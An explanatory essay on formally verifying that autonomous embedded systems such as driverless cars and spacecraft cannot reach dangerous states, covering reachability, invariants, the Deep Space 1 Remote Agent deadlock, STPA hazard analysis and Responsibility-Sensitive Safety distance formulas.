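# Proving that autonomous embedded systems cannot reach dangerous states

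## What must be proved, and about what kind of machine

An autonomous system is a machine that receives a goal from people and works out for itself how to reach it, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. The driverless car is the best-known example. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) collects eleven cases from a workshop of robotics and verification researchers, including a spacecraft that grasps debris in orbit, a drone that inspects mines without satellite navigation, and an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. Such machines depend on an embedded real-time system, a computer built into the machine whose outputs must be both correct and on time, so a brake command that comes too late counts as an error.

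Formal verification uses mathematics, not only trials, to try to prove that such a machine can never enter a dangerous state, for example two aircraft closer together than their minimum separation. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) write in *Assured Autonomy* that the field has produced useful methods for engineered systems in general over several decades, but has had limited impact on autonomous ones. Six years later, Farrell and colleagues describe the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved.

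### Automated or autonomous

Autonomy has no agreed definition. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The classification therefore depends on the surroundings as much as on the software. They class a robot in an assembly plant as merely automated, even if it works alone and intelligently, because the plant strictly controls what the robot can encounter, so its engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. Nobody has that control over what a car encounters in traffic.

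Topcu and colleagues define autonomy more loosely, as behaviour without direct control by a human operator, which would make the assembly robot autonomous too. The narrower definition is more useful for proofs, because a proof about the robot in its cell has to cover only what can enter the cell.

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) summarises the standard scale of car automation, which runs from 0 to 5. Adaptive cruise control is at level 1. At level 3 the car monitors the road and drives itself under certain conditions, but a human must take over when those conditions end. At level 4 the car stays in safe control even if the human ignores the request to take over, and at level 5 it drives in all conditions. The step from 3 to 4 matters most for a proof, because below level 4 the argument for safety can rely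 on a person taking the wheel.

### From a destination to a brake command

Most of these machines divide the work into layers. The perception layer estimates where the machine is and what surrounds it from the readings of cameras, radar and other sensors. The decision layer chooses goals, plans and manoeuvres. An executive carries out the plan step by step and reacts when a step fails. Control loops steer and brake the physical machine, whose motion changes what the sensors read next.

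Suppose a passenger asks a self-driving car to go to the railway station. In the design that Paden and colleagues describe, a route planner treats the road network as a weighted graph, finds the path with the lowest total weight and outputs waypoints along it. When the car nears a stop line, the behavioural layer selects a manoeuvre: stop, watch the other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and go when it is the car's turn. A motion planner converts "stop" into a trajectory that the car can physically follow, is comfortable for the passenger and avoids the obstacles the sensors have detected. The feedback controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and keeps correcting them, partly because the planner's model of the car is never quite accurate. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) still describes route, behaviour and trajectory planning as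 a widely adopted pipeline.

This car has no separate executive, and its behavioural layer does most of an executive's job. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, treats the executive as a separate layer, which he calls the "sequencer", and sorts the layers by how long they may take. Slow searches such as planning belong at the top, in a "deliberator", and the robot may change its behaviour several times before a search returns an answer. The sequencer picks the simple behaviour to run now, such as following a wall, and may not run computations that take long compared with how quickly the robot's surroundings change. The controller must finish every cycle within a fixed bound of time and memory. In Gat's example, a robot named Alfred, the controller always ran a rule that stopped the robot for an obstacle close ahead, slowed it for one further off, and otherwise sped it up gradually.

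Real designs blur these borders. Alfred's reaction to a collision belonged in the sequencer by Gat's own principles, but Gat put it in the controller because the motors were under strain and had to back off quickly. The delays matter more for a proof, because the world can change while the planner is still planning, and the proof has to cover the time in which the machine acts on an outdated plan. The proof also has to span the layers. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a machine must stop at least ten feet away from a pedestrian it sees. Checking even this rule requires reasoning about how the machine perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it then decides, and how it executes the decision, and each of these is described in different terms.

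### A robot with six states

A toy example shows the basic ideas. A delivery robot drives down a long hospital corridor, and people may step out of the doorways. The model tracks the distance to the next doorway, the robot's speed, and whether someone is in the way.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | far from the doorway, fast | B (slows down) |
| B | far, slow or standing | B (waits) or C (goes on) |
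| C | near, slow | A (nobody comes, the robot passes and speeds up) or D (someone steps out, the robot stops in time) |
| D | stopped, person in front | D (the person stays) or C (the person leaves) |
| E | near, fast | A (nobody comes) or F (someone steps out) |
| F | the robot has hit a person | F |

A state is all the information about the machine and its surroundings that determines what can happen next in the model. In a real machine, this includes the software's variables as well as position and speed. A transition is one permitted step from a state to the next. The model is non-deterministic because four of the six states have two possible successors and nothing in the model determines which one follows. The robot's decision layer makes the choice in B and a passer-by makes it in C, but in both cases the proof must cover every branch, however unlikely.

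The robot starts in A. After one step it can only be in B, after two steps in B or C, and after three in A, B, C or D. Further steps add no new states, so these four are the reachable set. The dangerous set contains only F. E is not dangerous itself, but it can lead to F in one step. The robot cannot reach E because the program always slows it down before it nears a doorway.

In symbols, let S₀ be the set of starting states and U the dangerous set. Put R₀ = S₀, and let Rₜ₊₁ contain every state that is one step away from some state in Rₜ. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) uses the same recursion for machines with continuous motion. Reach is the union of all the Rₜ. If W is the set of permitted behaviours of the surroundings, the safety claim reads:

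for every w in W: Reach(w) ∩ U = ∅

In words, the machine never reaches a dangerous state, whatever its surroundings do within the stated limits. *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* (2020) distinguishes a bounded form of the problem, which covers only a fixed number of transitions, from the unbounded form. The unbounded form can be settled for the toy example because its reachable set stops growing. When positions and speeds are continuous, the states can't be listed, so the computation has to use whole regions of them.

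The limits on W deserve as much attention as the formula. In the corridor, people may appear at any doorway and stay as long as they like, but the table also lists the assumption that a person who steps out in front of a slow robot leaves it room to stop. The proof therefore does not cover someone who trips and falls against the robot. Farrell and colleagues describe this as a common pattern of specification, in which the system guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold.

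The dangerous set can also represent the machine's surroundings. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defines the unsafe set for a vehicle on a racetrack as the fixed obstacles, the track boundaries and everywhere the moving obstacles could reach.

### Proof without enumeration

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. An invariant that excludes the dangerous states proves that the machine cannot reach them, without anyone having to trace its possible histories. The method comes from work on programs that run several processes at once. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) extended to these programs an earlier technique for single-process programs. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) recalls that the processes can interleave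 in so many orders that only a proof could ensure that such an algorithm worked.

An invariant may need to be stronger than the property it is used to prove. For the corridor robot, the condition "the robot has hit nobody and is not both near and fast" works. It holds in A, B, C and D, and the table shows that every step from these four states leads back to one of them. The condition "the robot has hit nobody" is too weak on its own. It holds at the start, but the step from E to F breaks it, and although E never occurs, the condition does not rule it out. Lamport also needed stronger conditions in his own example. To show that a message buffer never overflows, he attached more detailed conditions to each point of the two programs that share it, then checked that no step of either program made one of them false.

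The reachable set of a real machine usually takes too much computation to find exactly, so proofs use an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains it. If the over-approximation contains no dangerous states, neither does the reachable set. At night, when the corridor is empty, the robot never enters D, so its reachable set shrinks to A, B and C. The daytime set of A, B, C and D still contains this smaller set and excludes the dangerous state F, so the daytime proof also holds at night.

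An over-approximation that leaves out too much detail can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. Suppose an analyst drops speed from the model near the doorway, so that C and E merge into one state, "near and moving". The merged state has the steps of both, including the one to F, so the analysis reports a possible collision that the robot can never have.

### False alarms and missed dangers

That report is a false alarm. A missed danger is the opposite error, in which the method reports "safe" and the model can in fact reach a dangerous state. A method is sound if it never makes this second error. *Power System CBFs* (2026), on the control of electricity grids, describes its own safety certificate as "sound and one-sided". A clear gap between the over-approximation and the unsafe set proves safety, while an overlap settles nothing, because the overlapping part may hold only states that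 the system never enters. (The vocabulary varies. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) calls these false alarms "false negatives", where many readers would expect "false positives".)

Methods that examine only some of the possible runs can easily miss dangers. Suppose a programmer adds a step from A to E to the table, so that the robot may keep its speed when it is late. F is now reachable, but a tester who runs the robot through the empty corridor at night sees A, E, A, E for hours and records no collision.

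A method that answers "unsafe" to every question is sound, so the hard part is making the over-approximation tight enough to be useful. The racetrack study refines its set in successive rounds for as long as the on-board computer has time, and each round removes some false alarms. It also requires the check to finish before giving a verdict, because an incomplete check might have skipped the part where the sets meet. Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm wastes engineering effort or forbids a safe manoeuvre, whereas a missed danger makes the proof worthless where someone relies on it.

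### The machine that never moves

The corridor robot has another defect, which the proof does not cover. In B it may keep choosing to wait forever, in which case it will never deliver anything, even though it will hit nobody.

Lamport distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The robot never hits a person" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually passes each doorway" is a liveness property. A safety property in this technical sense need not involve a hazard, so "the robot never delivers to the wrong ward" is also one. Standing still keeps a machine out of the dangerous states only if standing still is not itself one of them. A car that stops on a level crossing is still in danger, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight.

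Proving liveness requires assumptions that proving safety does not. If the person in front of the robot never moves, no program can get the robot through the doorway. A proof that the robot arrives must therefore assume that people eventually move on, and must also show that the decision layer does not wait indefinitely. Liveness proofs for Lamport's programs needed the same kind of assumption to rule out runs in which one process takes every turn, although safety proofs could allow such runs.

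Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The robot passes the doorway within two minutes" is a safety property because it has definitely been violated if the robot hasn't passed after two minutes. This is convenient for embedded real-time systems, where "eventually" is seldom good enough. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) combines reaching a goal and avoiding certain states in a reach-avoid property over a fixed number of steps. No reachable set along the way may touch the states to avoid, and the last one must lie entirely inside the goal. Over-approximations can prove both conditions, because if the larger set avoids those states or lies inside the goal, so does the true reachable set it contains.

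### The right proof about the wrong thing

Everything so far belongs to verification, which Leahy and colleagues define informally as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation is determining whether those requirements are the right ones. The corridor robot passes verification, but in state D it stands in the middle of a hospital corridor for as long as someone stands in front of it, and it may be blocking a bed on its way to the operating theatre. No requirement forbids this, and further proofs about the six states would not reveal the problem because the model doesn't include beds.

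Leahy and colleagues point out that for many complex systems, only a model can be formally verified, and the result applies to the machine only if the model preserves the characteristics that the requirements depend on. On a freshly mopped floor the robot needs more room to brake, so the step from C to D may actually be a step from C to F, even though the proof is still correct for the model. Topcu and colleagues conclude that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and want its writers to state explicitly what it does not guarantee. This is hard to do for an autonomous machine, which will make decisions that no engineer listed beforehand.

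## Why on-board decision-making defeats ordinary testing

An ordinary software test runs one scenario. A test harness feeds the program a prepared sequence of inputs, and the tester compares each output with the one an engineer wrote down beforehand. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* points out that a good set of tests is expensive to design even for a simple system, and that testing a complex system often takes more resources than developing it. The method works well enough for a conventional spacecraft, whose software consists mostly of fixed command sequences that operators on Earth start one at a time. Pecheur gives three reasons why it works much less well for a spacecraft that chooses its own sequences.

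### The loop closes on board

The operators of a conventional spacecraft look at the data it sends back, choose a response and transmit a command. A test harness can send the same commands over the same channel, so a tester can exercise each sequence directly. On an autonomous spacecraft, the onboard software reads the sensors, selects the response and issues the command. To test a particular behaviour, the tester has to set up a situation in which the software will select it.

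NASA met this problem with the Remote Agent, the first artificial-intelligence software to control an operational spacecraft, which flew on the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Operators gave it goals instead of timed commands, for example to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and run the engine 90% of the time. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive carried out the tasks, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone used sensor readings to identify failed components. To test how the software handled a thruster failure during a turn, the team had to run a normal mission scenario for about six hours until the first turn. The most realistic testbeds ran no faster than real time, and other teams needed them too. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team managed only ten tests in four weeks on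 one such testbed.

### A response to every combination of events

Human operators can think about an unusual combination of events after it occurs, but an autonomous program must already contain a response, at least implicitly, to every combination that might occur. The right response can also depend on the machine's current configuration or, if the program learns, on its history.

The number of cases grows quickly. Suppose a program reads ten yes/no inputs in each decision cycle, such as "the camera is on" or "the battery is low". That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings per cycle, and over five cycles:

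1,024⁵ = 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ sequences

At one millisecond per test, running them all would take about 35,700 years. A sixth cycle would multiply that by 1,024.

Testers can run only a sample of the possible cases. For the Remote Agent's planner, the team generated tests so that every pair of parameter values occurred in at least one test. With ten yes/no parameters, six well-chosen tests cover every pair. But any three of those parameters have eight combinations, and six tests can include at most six. The pairwise tests found most of the 211 planner problems that the team recorded in 1998. They missed one that depended on the combination of three quantities: the time the ion engine needed to start, the time until the next opportunity for navigation pictures, and the duration of the turn towards the first asteroid. In most of the problems that surfaced later, the planner worked correctly but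 searched for so long that it ran out of time. The team had also designed the tests for turns of at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour.

The team then drew on more knowledge of the planner to choose its tests. The final flight scenario lasted two days, or 172,800 seconds, and a failure might force the planner to make a new plan at any time. By studying the planner's model of the spacecraft, the team identified 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. These tests exposed two more bugs. They also indicated that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of the possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case. However, the 88 tests represent the full two days only if the team, which identified the 25 moments by hand, identified them correctly.

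### The same inputs, a different run

Pecheur's third reason is that a program may react differently to the same inputs on two occasions. Autonomous software usually consists of several threads, parts of the program that take turns running on the processor. The operating system's scheduler sets the order in which they run, and the result can depend on that order. A program that passes a test may therefore fail the same test next time.

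Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. Real systems have many more threads. In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues count over a hundred in NASA's Mars Exploration Rover software. They argue that autonomy needs concurrency, partly because the software must respond to terrain, obstacles and machinery that change independently, and partly because its logic is so complex that programmers split it into interacting threads.

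A back-up computer is the usual protection against hardware failure, but it is little help against software failure if it runs the same program. Hardware fails from wear or damage, so a spare will probably still work when the first unit breaks. As Pecheur notes, programs fail almost exclusively because of design errors, which an identical copy shares. To protect against these errors, the back-up has to run software of a different design, as on the Space Shuttle.

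### Exploring states instead of sequences

Many different input sequences leave a program in the same state. Suppose that the program with ten inputs remembers ten yes/no facts from one cycle to the next, and that these facts and the new inputs fully determine what it does. It then has 1,024 states, with 1,024 possible readings in each. Trying every reading in every state takes 1,048,576 steps, or less than 18 minutes at a millisecond each. The result holds for any number of cycles, just as the corridor robot's four reachable states covered its whole working life.

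Model checking automates this search. A tool works through all the reachable states of a model, looks for a violation of a stated property, and prints the path to any violation it finds. It can return to an earlier state and try another branch without restarting, and it controls the scheduling, so it doesn't depend on luck to hit a rare order of steps. Each of the three threads has only 11 positions, so their 5.6 trillion possible orders pass through just 11³ = 1,331 combinations of positions, though the threads' variables add to the number of states. Pecheur expected model checking to cover millions of states within hours.

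The number of states explodes too, because each additional yes/no fact doubles it. A program that remembers 50 facts has as many states as the earlier example had sequences. A hundred threads of ten steps have 11¹⁰⁰ combinations of positions, which is more than 10¹⁰⁴, and one counter that can grow without limit makes the number infinite. Engineers therefore have to build a simplified model before they can run the search, and in Pecheur's experience building the model takes far more effort than the search. The simplification can also hide errors, since a property that holds in a model with four components may fail with five. Engineers can trace a reported error to the design or to a mistake in the model, but they can't do this for an error the search misses.

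A large state space doesn't always make a system impractical to check. Some model checkers use logical formulas to represent and process whole sets of states at once. NASA engineers used one to check a Livingstone model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars, and it processed about 10⁵⁰ states in less than a minute. That model was unusually easy to check because every state lay within three steps of the start. In other systems, the formulas themselves become too large.

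### Five errors before the flight

In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the model checker SPIN to the core of the Remote Agent's executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work. The executive ran several tasks at once, and these could conflict, for example if one needed the camera on and another needed it off. Each task therefore had to lock a property, such as "camera on", before making it true. A background process, the daemon, compared the locks with the spacecraft's actual state.

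The group checked two requirements. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked property failed, every task that relied on it had to end. The group condensed about 3,000 lines of Lisp code into a 500-line model with only a few tasks and properties. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

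The group found five errors: four concurrency errors and one harmless inefficiency. In one of the four, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, so the task ended without releasing it. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such interruptions. They acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors. The group had not proved that its simplified model preserved every error in the code, so it may have missed some, but each error it found in the model was also in the Lisp code.

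### A deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday, 17 May 1999, at about 11 a.m. Pacific time. The first surprise came soon after, when the planner's search took a different course from the one the team had seen on the ground under apparently identical conditions. The file of asteroid targets on board differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still found a correct plan. Nayak and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the planner was robust, but it also means that the final rehearsal on the ground had tested a different problem from the one in flight.

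At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped, although the rest of the agent and the spacecraft were working normally. By late afternoon the team had traced the problem to a race condition, an error whose effect depends on which thread reaches a certain point first. Two of the executive's threads were deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce.

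The code did contain a precaution against missing an event. Each event had a counter that went up by one whenever a thread signalled the event. Before going to sleep, a thread compared the counter with the value it had noted earlier. If the counter had gone up, the event had been signalled in the meantime and the thread carried on. Otherwise it slept until the next signal. Suppose the first thread has noted the value 7 for event 1.

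| Step | First thread | Second thread | Counter of event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compares 7 with 7, finds nothing new and is about to sleep | waits for its turn on the processor | 7 |
| 2 | loses its turn before it falls asleep | signals event 1, but no thread is asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody | 8 |
| 3 | still has no turn | finds no news of event 2 and sleeps until the first thread signals it | 8 |
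| 4 | gets its turn back and sleeps until the second thread signals event 1 | sleeps | 8 |

Neither thread can now wake the other. The first thread's comparison was correct in step 1 but out of date in step 4, and a sleeping thread doesn't check the counter again. Placing both the comparison and the wait in a critical section, code that the scheduler may not interrupt, fixes this.

Havelund's group had recommended this remedy in 1997, because one of the five errors had the same form. The daemon checked, found nothing new, and went to sleep, missing a failure that occurred between the check and the sleep. The in-flight error was in another part of the executive, which the programmers wrote after the 1997 check had ended. That check was a trial of the technology, and the group had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive.

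Over 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced the deadlock. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from JPL, which ran the mission, mentions about 3,000 runs on the ground without it. The deadlock occurs only if the scheduler switches threads in the short gap between test and wait. How often that happens depends on the operating system and on whatever else is running, so thousands of runs under one pattern of timing are weak evidence that the deadlock won't occur under another.

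After the failure, the Ames group spent a weekend testing whether its tools could have caught the error. It had no contact with the flight team and knew only that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some members read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and passed them to the others without saying which part they suspected. The others built a model of those lines, and by Sunday morning a model checker had reported the deadlock. However, members of both subgroups had recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. The weekend showed that model checking can quickly confirm a well-founded suspicion, which is easier than finding an unsuspected error in the complete program.

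### The patch that stayed on the ground

The spacecraft was never in danger. The mission's designers had made it possible to disable the Remote Agent completely with a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection. That left two ways the agent could do harm, by using up too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing improper commands. The team tested the first with a script that deliberately hogged those resources. For the second, engineers reviewed the commands from the normal scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules. When the executive stopped, the operators could take most of a day to investigate, which would not have been possible with a driverless car in traffic.

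The team soon had a patch for the race and a six-hour scenario to meet the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives, and it tested the two together overnight. Deep Space 1's managers accepted the scenario but rejected the patch, because it had not had enough testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. So the agent flew again with a known error, and the team prepared a procedure in case it deadlocked again. Garret (2002), in *Lisping at JPL*, recalls that the team fixed the race during the flight, but Nayak and colleagues and Havelund and colleagues all report that the patch was never sent.

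The decision to fly with a known error was consistent with how the project had handled changes for months. From January 1999 a board reviewed every proposed correction to the Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. Each correction altered a system that had already been through several rounds of testing, and near the launch of the experiment there was no time to repeat them. The board often preferred to leave a bug in place and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not be triggered. This is another drawback of relying on tests, since their results apply to one version of the program and every repair makes them partly obsolete.

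A different fault occurred during the six-hour run on Friday. A message about the state of the ion engine never reached the agent, so the agent's information about the engine was no longer correct. The error happened to be harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives.

### A concurrency fault, not a bad decision

The deadlock is good evidence for Pecheur's third reason, the variation between runs with the same inputs. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of on-board decisions, because the executive stopped carrying out the plan and the planner had not chosen a dangerous action. The mistake that caused it can occur in any program with several threads, even one that makes no decisions of its own. It is relevant to autonomy because autonomous software tends to need many threads.

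The experiment by Brat and colleagues has the same limit. They took a prototype executive for a Mars rover, put back errors that its developers had already fixed, and had participants look for them. Some participants used conventional testing, and others used model checking or two other kinds of analysis tool. After nearly 400 hours of work with the advanced tools, the researchers concluded that these can outperform testing on concurrency errors, but warned that their results do not generalise.

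Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, who helped develop the Remote Agent, argue in *Remote Agent Experiment* that its behaviour does not differ qualitatively from that of conventional fault protection or attitude control (the software that keeps a spacecraft pointed in the right direction). These systems also act on the current state without waiting for an operator. Engineers can predict their behaviour within certain bounds and gain confidence in them through testing, and Bernard and colleagues think the same is true of the Remote Agent.

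The engineers are right that closing the loop on board was not new, but the planner's record makes it hard to rely on testing alone. A great many tests had failed to reveal that the planner could run out of time when three quantities happened to take certain values, and the fault was in the decision software itself. Several of the same engineers also wrote, with Nayak, that the deadlock was a strong reason for research into formal verification.

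### Events nobody listed and answers nobody wrote down

Faster computers and better search methods help with a large number of known cases. Leahy and colleagues describe two further difficulties that speed does little to reduce.

The first is what they call "unknown unknowns", conditions that nobody anticipated or understood when designing the machine. They can arise because the machine works somewhere other than the place it was designed for, because its surroundings change over time, or because the machine itself changes them. Testers cannot prepare an input for an event that nobody has thought of. Model checking also misses the event if the model leaves it out, as the corridor robot's model left out the beds. The mismatched asteroid file on Deep Space 1 was a mild example. The team could easily have tested both versions if anyone had suspected that there were two.

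The other difficulty is that a tester can stage a situation that calls for a legal or ethical judgement, but has no agreed correct output to compare the machine's choice with. Designers traditionally dealt with legal and ethical requirements while designing a system and left them out of its verification. Once a machine chooses its own actions, whether it stays within the law depends on what it decides in each situation, so the requirements have to be restated as checkable properties of its decisions. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system. Besides judging from observations that a patient needs help, it has to choose the best kind of help and decide how to explain it to the patient, how far to encourage them to take part, and whether to bring in someone else.

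People who make these decisions have to act reasonably, and others can usually recognise when they do. It is very difficult to turn "reasonably" into precise requirements for a machine. Leahy and colleagues call for standard processes to translate legal, ethical and social expectations into specifications, and they expect to find some expectations that no existing specification language can express.

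## Writing down the dangerous states and the assumptions

The proof about the corridor robot started from a list of the dangerous states U and a list of the behaviours W that the robot's surroundings may show. Both lists fitted into a small table. Engineers of a real car have to derive such lists from a sentence like "do not hit a pedestrian".

### From losses to constraints

Hazard analysis is the search for situations that must not occur. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for practising engineers. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which no part breaks. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that is about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer's process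 model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, now wrongly shows that the craft has landed. The computer therefore disables the thrusters, and the lander crashes.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps. The analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure (who commands what, and what feedback comes back), identify unsafe commands, and look for scenarios that could lead to them. A loss is the harm itself, such as a pedestrian's death. The Finnish research centre VTT defines a hazard as a state that precedes a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. In this example, the hazard to write down is that the car is moving with a pedestrian in its path and too little room to stop, because designers can control whether that happens but not whether a pedestrian survives an impact.

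*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous, and each leads to its own form of constraint. For a car's brake command, the result might look like this:

| Problem with the command | Example | Constraint on the software |
|---|---|---|
| missing | no braking for a pedestrian in the car's path | must brake when a pedestrian is in the path and within braking range |
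| harmful in this situation | hard braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind | must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear |
| too early, too late or out of order | braking two seconds after the pedestrian comes within range | must brake within one second of that moment |
| ends too soon or lasts too long | releasing the brake with the pedestrian still in front | must keep braking until the car has stopped or the path is clear |

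Training slides from the Japanese agency IPA recommend labelling every unsafe command and constraint with the hazard it belongs to. If an engineer later wants to relax the one-second limit, the label shows which danger the limit is meant to prevent. The four categories prompt the analysts to consider cases they might have skipped, but the method doesn't prove that their list is complete.

Constraints can also contradict each other. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi et al., 2023) gives an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, a car cannot pass it without breaking one of the rules. Once both rules are written as formulas, a program can find the conflict before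 the car encounters it, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority.

### "Do not hit a pedestrian" as a formula

Even the word "hit" needs a decision. A pedestrian may walk into a parked car, and no software can prevent that, so the property should apply only while the car is moving. With v for the car's speed and d for the gap between car and pedestrian, it reads:

at all times: if v > 0, then d > 0

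"Pedestrian" is harder to define. If the formula covers only objects that the software has labelled as pedestrians, a car that mistakes a person for a plastic bag can run her over and still satisfy the formula. The formula has to cover actual people, and a separate assumption has to state how reliably the perception layer detects them.

The property doesn't yet tell the car when to brake. Take a car at 10 m/s (36 km/h) that needs one second to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 10 m before the brakes act and another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m until it stops, so it must react while the pedestrian is still more than 20 m away. With ρ for the response time and b for the braking, the general condition is:

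d > v·ρ + v²/(2b)

This condition gives the exact boundary of the state that the corridor robot's table called "near, fast". At 20 m/s the same car needs 60 m, so doubling the speed triples the distance. The value of b assumes a certain road surface, and ρ has to include the time for sensing, computing and building up brake pressure. The formula also assumes that the pedestrian is standing still.

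Requiring that a dangerous state never occur is also a choice. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that instead allows fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Nobody can check a program against that number directly, and measuring it would mean driving an unverified system for a very long time. Engineers therefore use the number to derive how reliable the sensors, brakes and control system have to be. That derivation also needs to be verified, which Leahy and colleagues list as a research problem.

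*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes FRET, a tool that translates requirements from a restricted form of English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. The engineer still has to make all the choices above before writing the requirements in that restricted English.

### Three models of other people

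The standing pedestrian has to be replaced by one who can move, and there are three common ways to describe what she may do.

A worst-case model allows everything that is physically possible. Suppose a pedestrian may step out at any moment at 1.5 m/s. Someone standing one metre from the car's path can be in it after 0.67 seconds, but the car needs a full second to respond. At any speed, the car will reach a point where she can step in front of it too late for it to stop. The only safe policy is never to drive past people on a pavement. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, makes a similar point about motorways. A car with other cars on every side cannot rule out a collision, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked. A worst-case proof is the strongest kind because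 it doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour, but in traffic a car often has no action that can be proved safe in this way.

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each behaviour. It is usually a Markov decision process, in which every action leads to each possible next state with a given probability. The proof then bounds the probability of reaching a dangerous state, so the car is allowed to drive past people who will almost certainly stay where they are. This bound depends on the probabilities in the model. If one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out at the critical moment, and they act independently, a car that passes 1,000 of them has a 9.5% chance of meeting at least one who does. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the chance is 63%. The probabilities may also change with the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can correctly predict the accident rate of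 one driving program and still fail for the next, because the new program may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

A rule-abiding model assumes that other people follow certain rules, for example that a pedestrian facing a red light stays on the pavement. The car can then pass her at normal speed, and the proof needs no statistics. But the proof does not cover a pedestrian who crosses anyway.

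### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is a rule-abiding model of this kind. It starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers can't prepare for everything that others might do, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst that will happen. RSS defines "reasonable" numerically and formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

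For the first rule, imagine that the car in front brakes as hard as anyone may reasonably expect. The car behind takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. Then it brakes too, more gently. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero, if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a the highest acceleration during it. The rear car brakes with at least b_min, and the front car with at most b_max. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the front car.

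Let both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². These values are only an illustration. The gap has to be 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, which the car covers in 2.8 seconds. Other assumptions give very different gaps:

| Assumptions | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| as above | 56.5 m |
| response in 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| rear car brakes with at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
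| both of these changes | 22.0 m |
| front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

When the gap falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous, and the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, accelerating by no more than a during the response time and then braking by at least b_min. If it always does this, and the front car never brakes harder than b_max or reverses, the rear car never hits it.

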